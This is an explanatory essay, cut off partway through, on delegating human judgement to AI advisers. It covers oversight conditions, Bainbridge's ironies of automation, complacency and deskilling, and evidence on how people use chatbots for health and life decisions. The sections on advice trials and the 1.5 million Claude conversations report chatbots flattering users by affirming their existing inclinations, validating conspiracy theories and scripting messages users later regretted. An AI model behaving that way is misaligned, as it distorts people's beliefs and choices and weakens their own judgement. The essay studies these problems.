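# Delegating Human Judgement to AI Advisers: Oversight, Complacency and Deskilling

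## What it means to delegate a judgement and still oversee it

An AI adviser is a system that recommends a judgement or an action, which a person may accept or reject. General chatbots such as ChatGPT act as advisers when people ask them about a symptom, a job offer or a failing marriage, and hospitals, accountancy firms and software companies use more specialised ones. The usual hope is that people will benefit from the machine's knowledge and stay in charge. Engineers and psychologists studying the people who supervised automated plants and cockpits doubted that they could do both, decades before chatbots existed.

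Suppose a sixty-year-old woman has felt dizzy on standing up for two weeks. She asks a chatbot about it, as patients now do to research symptoms and prepare for appointments, according to Sim's *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (2026). She does not think to mention the blood-pressure tablet she started last month, and the chatbot suggests drinking more water. In Benton's *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health* (2026), Jordan Dale, a physician at Houston Methodist Hospital, gives missing context like this as a reason AI answers go wrong. Her doctor enters the same symptom and a list of her medicines into OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool that had 703,265 monthly users among American clinicians by June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Suppose the tool answers that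 the tablet is the likely cause and that a lower dose should help.

Both women have taken advice, but whether either has delegated the judgement depends on what she does next. To delegate a judgement is to let another party's judgement settle a question, whether or not one keeps the formal right to decide. The patient has delegated if she drinks more water and cancels her appointment. The doctor has delegated if she lowers the dose because the AI recommended it, even though she signs the prescription. If she first measures her patient's blood pressure lying and standing, finds the drop that the explanation predicts, and changes the dose for that reason, she has used the advice but settled the question herself. The prescription is the same either way, so delegation is hard to see from outside.

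Delegating a judgement is often sensible, as when people rely on pharmacists and mechanics, but the other party can be wrong. Oversight is the ability to notice that a delegated judgement is wrong, with the authority, time and skill to correct it. Rejecting an adviser's recommendation is an override, and rejecting a correct recommendation is a false override. The number of overrides is a poor measure of the quality of oversight, because a doctor who rejected every recommendation would never follow a bad one but would also reject all the correct ones.

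### Three ways to divide the work

In the loosest arrangement, the AI supplies facts or possibilities and a person forms the judgement. In another, the AI recommends a specific action and a person signs it off before anything happens. In a third, the AI decides and people audit the decisions afterwards.

Utah has combined the second and third in a single pilot. Since January 2026 it has let Doctronic, a health technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the aim as "safely delegating these repetitive tasks to AI". A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, including blood-pressure drugs, answers a few questions and pays $4 (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). In the first phase, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes out (Utah Department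 of Commerce, 2026). According to Nonalgorithmic, this phase covers the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, and Doctronic's physicians then review the next 1,000 after they have gone out. From then on, the system works alone and involves a clinician only when its rules require it.

The dizzy patient's tablet could come up for renewal during any of these phases. Sign-off can stop a bad renewal before it reaches her, but a physician has to review every case. An audit comes too late for her, though auditors who look across hundreds of cases may see a pattern that isn't visible in one. Once the system works alone, a clinician sees only the cases that its rules pick out, and hers will not be among them if the system's questions don't reveal the dizziness. Her renewal could then follow every rule in the system and still be a mistake, because nobody asked her the right question. The Utah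 Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised a similar concern when it recommended suspending the programme immediately, warning that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years.

The pilot has so far produced little evidence on this point. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, and the figures of 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events come from Doctronic itself. Agreement is also a poor measure of safety if the doctors saw the AI's answer first, because a reviewer who approved every answer without checking it would agree 100% of the time.

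Much larger handovers are also under discussion. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that executives at other companies were criticising a view common inside Anthropic, that people should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected that account of his position and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task.

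The three arrangements describe how work is formally divided. In practice, without any change to the rules, a doctor can start treating the answers of a tool meant only to inform her as decisions, and a physician who signs off renewals can stop reading them.

### What oversight requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. She has causal power, meaning that she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. She has epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation and how to put it right. She has self-control, meaning that she can choose a course of action and follow it through. Her intentions also fit the role, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends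 on the setting.

A slightly different case shows how these can fail. This time the tablet isn't causing the patient's symptom. She is anaemic from a slow bleed in her stomach, and a blood test showing the anaemia has been in her record since last week. The recommendation to lower the dose is wrong but plausible, and it might well be right for most patients with the same symptom who take the same tablet.

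The doctor first has to notice when the AI is wrong, and its explanation may not help her much. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) contrasts a chatbot's rationale with an established clinical score, which a doctor can work through line by line. The rationale is further output that the doctor has to verify, and it may not reflect how the system reached its answer.

A doctor may feel that the advice does not fit her patient without knowing a better answer. This is more likely when she is working outside her own field, and Harvard Medical School reports that clinicians often use OpenEvidence for such questions. She can then look further, refer the patient to a colleague, or risk overriding the advice.

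An overseer may have authority in name only. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence the system, for example because the stop button is broken or the workplace ignores the overseer's interventions by default. Paperwork can weaken authority more subtly. If an override requires a written report and acceptance requires none, they suggest, a person who cannot quite justify her doubt may let the recommendation stand. Time pressure can have a similar effect. In extreme cases the overseer has a split second to intervene, but more ordinarily a physician has forty renewals to approve before lunch. Dull work can undermine self-control even without time pressure, as when someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, in their example, stops paying attention because nothing happens.

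Even a conscientious person can have intentions that conflict with good oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must guard against unfair rankings and also invite only the best candidates, but who can correct unfairness only by inviting people the system ranked lower. In Utah, Doctronic's own physicians review its renewals. This is a reason to want figures from someone outside the company, though it isn't evidence that the physicians review badly.

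In every one of these failures, the doctor keeps the formal right to decide and probably the blame. Sterz and colleagues point out that moral responsibility requires causal power, knowledge and self-control, so on their account a person who lacks them is not morally responsible for the outcome, whatever she has signed. They distinguish this from legal responsibility. People in that position seem to sense their lack of responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an oversight experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These findings are self-reported, and a designer would also want to know whether the same people caught fewer errors.

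No overseer catches every error, so the harm a missed error can do also matters. Greengrass borrows a property called non-criticality from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. It means that a wrong suggestion cannot, by itself, end the search for a diagnosis or trigger a serious action. If the clinic checks every dizzy patient's blood results regardless of what the AI recommends, the patient still gets her diagnosis even when the doctor misses the error.

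### Bainbridge's ironies

Correcting a mistake takes skill, and Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument that automation destroys the source of that skill. *Ironies of Automation* is about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts from the claim that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. The designers automate what they can specify and leave the operators whatever they could not think how to automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

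Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than running the process normally, because something has already gone wrong, yet the person taking over has had less practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Fine timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be no better than a novice. Such operators also cannot interpret the dials with confidence, because an odd reading could come from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged correction.

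Knowledge also fades without use. People easily recall what they recall often, and operators develop the understanding they need to improvise in an unfamiliar situation only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. They cannot learn it from lectures without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also lose short-term knowledge of what the process is doing. Manual operators would come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator summoned by an alarm lacks that knowledge. A clinician called in under Doctronic's rules for a difficult renewal would be in much the same position.

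Bainbridge thought monitoring was worse, though it sounds easier. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but somebody must still notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even a perfectly attentive operator could not recheck the computer's decisions as they happen, because the computer is there to make them faster and better, using more variables than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

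Some of this applies directly to an adviser that answers questions and controls nothing. Bainbridge also considered computer advice, and observed that an operator who follows it reacts more slowly than one who works out the actions unaided, and gets no practice in thinking. The worst cases in the paper depend on speed, though, and Bainbridge grants at the end that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A doctor with a dizzy patient usually has days to decide. But a manual operator often learns within seconds that an action was wrong, while a doctor who lowers the wrong dose may never find out, especially if the patient goes elsewhere. Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper, and the size of these effects in any particular job would have to be measured.

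Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, train on a simulator. Where people have to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

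### Four ways it goes wrong

*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. It can go on for months without a bad result, because most of the unchecked advice is correct. Since the right amount of checking depends on the error rate, a doctor who looks closely at one recommendation in fifty may be complacent about one system and careful enough about another. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that turning one's attention to other work is rational when a system performs well. They borrow the term "learned carelessness" from Parasuraman and Manzey for what can follow a long run without bad consequences.

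*Automation bias* occurs in a particular decision, when a person follows automated advice despite available evidence against it (which Greengrass calls commission) or misses a problem because the system did not flag it (omission). The doctor makes an error of commission if she has read the anaemic patient's blood test and still follows the tool's advice to lower the dose. If she never opened the results because the tool raised no warning, the error is one of omission. Errors of omission overlap with complacency, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards which of the two occurred.

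*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill that a person once had, through lack of practice or changed habits. It develops slowly, and good advice from the AI hides it. It appears in unaided performance, meaning how well the person does the task without the AI. Direct evidence in medicine is still thin. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found one study, of colonoscopists in Poland. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon of Duke Health says, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," but this describes discomfort rather than a measured loss of skill.

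The suspected route to deskilling is cognitive offloading, the use of an external aid in place of one's own memory or reasoning. A doctor who looks up a dose is offloading, which is not a fault in itself. Greengrass sees the danger when clinicians also stop judging for themselves whether the reasoning is adequate and whether the answer fits the case. A doctor can delegate the recall and ranking of diagnoses and still oversee the result, but if she delegates those judgements too, she can no longer check it independently.

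*Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work through which people learn it. *AI In Dental Education* says that it occurs during formative training, while deskilling occurs among experienced clinicians. Natali (2025) describes a closely related problem, "upskilling inhibition", in which trainees miss the difficult cases that would have built their diagnostic judgement. Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because a trainee has no earlier, better performance to compare with, so an examiner would have to compare her with people who trained without the AI. Greengrass adds mis-skilling, in which the AI's errors become part of a clinician's own reasoning and remain there after the system is switched off.

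Losing a skill does not always harm anyone. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, told the same meeting as Poon about an old fear that young doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Tanner reports him as saying that fifteen or twenty years later they do not need to, because the technology now handles many of those complications itself. The comparison applies to an AI adviser only if nobody relies on the doctor to catch its mistakes. If the hospital does rely on her for that, she needs her diagnostic skill whether the system is running or down.

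## How often people take health and life decisions to chatbots, and what follows

When a hospital uses an AI adviser, a clinician is at least nominally there to catch its mistakes. A person at home who asks a chatbot about a rash, or about leaving her husband, has only herself to catch them. How much this matters depends on whether people are only looking things up or letting the answer determine what they do. Surveys measure how often people look things up far better than they measure how often the answer determines what people do.

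### What people ask for

In late June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and similar shares use them to understand lab results, treatments or a doctor's diagnosis. Fifteen percent use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

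A poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026) had produced similar figures that March. Of 1,343 adults, 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek medical care. In a second poll, taken in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Far more adults in the March poll had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%) in the past year. Many search engines now include AI summaries in their results, so more people may be reading AI health information than went looking for it.

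Most of these uses involve no delegation. Someone who pastes her lab results into a chatbot before an appointment still expects the doctor to interpret them. Using a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor is different, because false reassurance also keeps the user away from the person most likely to notice the error. KFF found that 58% of people who had used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health. By these figures, roughly one in eight American adults, and one in five of those under 30, asked AI about a physical health matter and did not follow up. Not all of them delegated the decision, since some had a trivial question and others could not get an appointment. The figure also leaves out people who had already made up their minds before seeing a doctor.

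In the Pew survey, 47% of users called the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% called it unhelpful. How much they say they trust it depends on how the pollster asks. KFF found that 69% of people who used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable information, while in a Gallup poll reported by PBS only about a third of recent users trusted its accuracy. Gallup offered a neutral answer, which another third chose. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, though KFF did not test whether they could. The share was 69% among monthly users and 51% among people who rarely or never used AI for health.

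Pew also asked its respondents about AI in healthcare, and most wanted a person to make the final decision. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% would be uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who would be comfortable. For translation, 78% would accept AI, but most of them wanted a human to do a final review. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in them.

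The people who want a doctor to check the AI are partly different from the third of the same sample who use chatbots for their health with no reviewer. Among adults who are more excited than concerned about AI, 60% use chatbots for health, against 21% of those who are more concerned. A person can also want a doctor to check the chatbot's advice and still use the chatbot when no doctor is available. At home, the user makes the final call. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, she has all the causal power she needs, since she can close the window, but she may have very little epistemic access.

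### Cost, access and the absence of a doctor

In KFF's March poll, 65% of users gave speed as a major reason for turning to a chatbot. About one in five cited the cost of seeing a provider, and about as many cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% cited the lack of a provider or an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. A third of users with household incomes below $40,000 cited cost. Uninsured adults were twice as likely as insured adults to have asked AI about their mental health. Sometimes a doctor is unavailable for only a few days, and 28% of users had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone. In the Pew survey, 18% of adults used chatbots to ask about things they were uncomfortable talking about.

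It is unfair to compare a chatbot with a good doctor who has time to talk if the alternative is a search engine, a worried relative or nothing. People judge urgency rather poorly by themselves. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a systematic review in which laypeople chose the right level of care in 47% to 62% of cases across four studies. An adviser could improve on that even if it fell well short of a doctor's standard.

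This is a strong argument for letting people use chatbots, but it applies to a minority of current use. Kikuchi and colleagues found that college graduates and people with upper incomes are more likely than others to use chatbots for health. Lower-income adults, who should have most to gain, are also more sceptical. Yam and colleagues found that 25% of them expect AI to improve patients' health and 41% expect AI to worsen it, while 55% of upper-income adults expect an improvement. The argument also establishes only that a chatbot could help someone without a doctor, and whether it does depends on what that person does with the answer.

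### Whether people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The trial recruited 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered some questions about it, and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in May 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight, the chatbot discussed the person's own problem. These groups differed in how safety-minded the chatbot's instructions were, whether the instructions asked for actionable advice, and whether the chatbot could see the participant's personal details and earlier answers. The ninth, a control group, chatted with it about their hobbies. All participants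 filled in mood and well-being questionnaires before and straight after the conversation, and about 95% returned to do so again two to three weeks later.

At that point, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, which had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed its advice on those. So most people will report acting on a friendly chatbot's suggestions whatever the subject, and discussing a personal problem adds about 16 percentage points. Giving the chatbot access to personal details raised the rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two variations made no reliable difference.

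Luettgau and colleagues were most concerned about the role of stakes. They used a language model to rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and found that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, more than 60% of the time. Even among participants who rated their own problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice. We would expect someone overseeing an adviser to hesitate more as the possible damage grows, but these participants apparently did not. However, most of them brought fairly low-stakes problems, and the researchers could not ethically vary the stakes themselves. Following serious advice is also not in itself a failure of oversight, since the advice may have been good and the person may have asked a friend about it first.

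The advice had no lasting benefit for people's well-being. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than those who had discussed hobbies, as might be expected after 20 minutes spent talking about a problem such as a bad job or back pain. The gap had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than people who did not, but this was equally true in the hobby group, so the reason may only be that people who are ready to change something tend both to take advice and to feel better. In every group, about 6% to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short screening questionnaires for depression or anxiety. The trial had no group that didn't use the chatbot, so its results cannot show whether either kind of conversation is better than none.

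The study also offers some reassurance about harm. The researchers screened every reply before it reached a participant and replaced any that looked harmful. A later review found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen one. These results apply to a single conversation with members of the general public. The researchers did not recruit patients or test whether technical medical advice was accurate.

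Participants reported their own behaviour, weeks later, to the people who had arranged the advice, which weakens the evidence. If a chatbot tells someone to ring her sister when she already meant to, she will truthfully say that she followed its advice, even though she delegated nothing. Testing whether advice changes a decision requires a decision with a known alternative, in which the person has something to lose.

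Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) set up such a decision in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered participants in a lottery with a real £97 prize and asked them to commit in advance to how they would split it between themselves and the charity Against Malaria Foundation. Some people first discussed the split in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, others with another participant, and a third group decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

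Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, by around 0.9 standard deviations each, which is a large difference. The chatbot also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation against the humans' 65. Yet donations did not differ significantly. People who talked to the chatbot gave £25.80 on average, those who talked to a human gave £28.30, and those who talked to nobody gave £30.40.

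The transcripts suggest that this happened because the model adjusted its advice towards what the person already wanted to do. When the researchers put the donation question to it directly, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 tries. When it proposed an amount in conversation, the amount was about £37, almost exactly what the human advisers proposed. Using prompts that score sycophancy (a tendency to agree with or flatter the user), the researchers found that 87% of the chatbot advisers affirmed what the participant was inclined to do, against 47% of the humans. Almost no adviser of either kind openly challenged a participant.

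This may reconcile the two experiments. If a chatbot mostly gives people a better-argued version of what they already wanted, they can report following it at high rates while behaving much as they would have anyway. But the evidence that the chatbot made no difference compared with no advice was statistically weak, and a true gap of a few pounds would be easy to miss in groups of about 150. Both advice groups had also stated a preferred split before the chat, which may have anchored them. Donations depend on personal values, and most people have a view on them before they ask for advice. A chatbot has much more room to influence the woman with the dizzy spells, who has no view about her blood-pressure tablet.

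There is less evidence on how people use chatbots to make health decisions than the number of users would suggest. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, reports that people in experiments were less likely to say they would follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. It also notes that these studies mostly measured intentions and rarely observed what patients did afterwards.

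### What 1.5 million conversations reveal

An experiment that assigns each person a single chat also misses the people who come back every day. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using an automated tool that summarises patterns without displaying users' raw messages. Two of the four authors worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team searched for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values.

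A woman might ask an AI about her husband's coldness. If it confirms, without evidence, her suspicion that he is plotting against her, the conversation has *reality distortion potential*. If it calls him a narcissist and tells her she should leave, and she accepts this without considering what she wants from the marriage, the conversation has *value judgement distortion potential*. If it writes the message that ends the marriage and she sends it unchanged, the conversation has *action distortion potential*. In the last two cases, she has delegated something that is hard to check against outside facts because the standard is her own values.

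Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe reality distortion, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but people use chatbots so much that this is still a great many conversations. Rates were higher in personal areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the wording, the emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours" before sending. The users appeared to send the messages almost unchanged and came back for the next one.

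Among chats that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Ratings may capture what pleases people in the moment and miss what they would endorse later, which would be a problem for any developer who trains models on them. Or people may really want to defer, and would still want to on reflection. A thumbs-up given before the message has been sent does not show which explanation is right. In the same ratings data, disempowerment potential appears to have become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed over that time, and Sharma and colleagues do not commit to a cause.

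The one in a thousand is a rate of *potential* disempowerment, because a transcript contains what somebody typed and little about what she did or what she values. A person who asks for a complete script may be saving ten minutes on a message she would have written much the same way. The paper states that deferring to an adviser or losing a skill is disempowering only if it leads to one of the three distortions. It does report some cases of actual harm. Some users sent messages drafted by the AI and came back regretting it, with remarks like "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories that the AI had validated. But the data don't show how many users regretted a message without telling Claude, or how many were glad they sent one, so the figure can't be turned into a rate of harm.

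The most serious claims come from individual cases. Luettgau and colleagues mention high-profile ones alleging that conversations with chatbots contributed to severe distress, psychotic episodes or suicide. To establish such an allegation, a court would have to decide what the person would have done without the chatbot, which a transcript does not show. The advice trial does not rebut these allegations, because it tested one short, screened conversation, while the cases concern people in distress over long periods.

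### Why good models did not produce good decisions

In medicine, unlike marriage, researchers can write a case with a known right answer and check whether people reach it. Bean, Payne and colleagues did this in an Oxford study of 1,298 people in the UK, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a reasonable person should consider. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally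 use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

The models were GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which can search the web. The researchers also gave each model the full scenario with no human involved.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the right action when given the full case |
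|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better or worse than the control group at choosing an action, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

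The knowledge was lost in two places. Some of it never reached the conversation because participants did not tell the model enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely, and in 16 the opening message left out information the model needed. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. A dizzy patient, for example, might not mention her new tablet. A doctor would normally ask, and much of diagnosis depends on the answers. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic outpatient study in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history alone agreed with the final one in 66 of 80 cases.

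The larger loss came after the chatbot had already given a right answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations or more, but participants' final answers included one only about half as often. An average conversation contained 2.21 suggested conditions, of which 34% were correct. Participants narrowed these down to 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selection was hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. They were free to reject bad suggestions but mostly could not tell them from good ones. This is among the most direct measurements of lay oversight available.

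The models' answers were sometimes inconsistent or wrong. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. One model gave a user in Britain both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether this could be stress, and got narrow answers. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A few did better, including one who appears to have deliberately held back a symptom and used it later to test the model's suggestions. This is a sensible way to check an adviser when no other check is available.

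Bean and colleagues summed up the trial on their website by writing that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The second claim goes further than the data. The control group was better at naming conditions but no better at deciding what to do, which is what matters most to a patient at home. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

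The models are also old. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. Their data support that doubt. Scores on medical exam questions were poor predictors of how well people did with a model's help, as were tests in which a second language model played the patient. Command R+ was the weakest of the three models at naming conditions on its own, but it mentioned the right one to real users most often. A newer model could recover much of the first loss by asking for missing details, such as recent medicines when a user asks about dizziness. The second loss depends on how the model presents its answer and how the user interprets it, so more medical knowledge alone would not fix it.

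Some of the problems persist in models released after GPT-4o. In an experiment described by HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, GPT-5 received each case several times in the same words, and in 42% of cases its advice was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* also summarises a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the emergencies, the product recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department. If the case mentioned that family or friends were playing the symptoms down, as relatives commonly do, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a partial replication, argues that the way such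 tests present their cases accounts for some of the failures, so the failure rate among real users could differ.

A separate randomised trial had a similar result to the Oxford one. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues had laypeople judge how urgently a case needed care, before and after using a tool. Their accuracy did not change with a language model (54.8% before and 54.2% after), but it rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a good symptom checker, a program built for this purpose. In interviews, users said they let the technology gather and analyse information but made the final decision themselves, so the improvement did not require them to hand the decision over.

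A purpose-built tool may also change what patients do outside an experiment. On *2 Minute Medicine*, a site that summarises medical research, Xi (2026) describes a study by Cotte and colleagues of the care people intended to seek, and the care they sought, after using an AI symptom checker. The patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. This is the kind of benefit that proponents of the access argument expect for people who cannot get an appointment soon, but the symptom checker is a much narrower tool than the chatbots most people use.

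## How accurate experts, models and the two together are

The members of the public in the Oxford trial could barely tell a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. A doctor should be better at this, but a doctor with an accurate adviser is often no more accurate than the better of the two alone. The explanation starts with how accurate people and machines are separately, which psychologists measured long before language models existed.

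### Clinical and statistical prediction

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist and psychotherapist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using information about a person to predict, for example, whether a prisoner will break parole or a patient will recover from a psychosis. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information in her head. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule weighs it, typically by multiplying each item by a weight based on past cases and adding up the results. Meehl compared only how the information is weighed. An expert may still be needed to gather it, and her impression of the person can be one of the items in the sum.

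Meehl found about twenty studies that compared expert judgement with statistical prediction, and the statistical method did at least as well in all but one. In one of these studies, Theodore Sarbin had college counsellors predict the grades of first-year students. An equation predicted the same grades from only two numbers, the student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test. The counsellors had both numbers, further test results and an interview, but their predictions were no more accurate.

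William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies from psychology and medicine in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Fixed rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the rule was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, the experts were in 6% to 16%, and the two were about equally accurate in the rest. The rules' advantage held across different kinds of task and regardless of the experts' experience. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, where one might expect human insight to help most.

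An average advantage of 10% is modest, and near-ties were common. But a near-tie still favours the rule, because applying it to another thousand cases costs almost nothing. The few studies in which the experts were clearly more accurate were not concentrated in any one field, though in most of them the experts had more information than the rule. Meehl had allowed for this, giving the example of an observer who knows that a man won't make his usual trip to the cinema because he has just broken his leg.

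These results undermine the assumption that an expert must judge better than a machine, but they don't show that a chatbot would judge better than an expert. Researchers had fitted each rule to past cases of the outcome it was meant to predict, so they could state its error rate. People ask chatbots many questions for which nobody has measured the error rate. A rule also gives the same answer every time it receives the same facts, while an expert may judge them differently on different days. Language models can be inconsistent too, and GPT-5 gave different answers when it received identical cases repeatedly. Their accuracy therefore has to be measured directly.

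### Current models against doctors

Microsoft published such a measurement in *Science* in October 2026 and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors with textbooks and online references correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

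Most earlier tests gave a model all the facts at once, but MAI-DxO has to gather them itself. It chooses what to ask the patient, orders medical tests based on the answers, and keeps revising its working diagnosis, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described how they built a simulation from 304 puzzling cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published with their eventual diagnoses.

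The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, for example that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and that antibiotics have not helped. They can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only when specifically asked for it. If they order a test that the real doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because "not available" would reveal that they were on the wrong track. Another model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 on a scale that doctors wrote, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. Doctors reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and found none that leaked the diagnosis.

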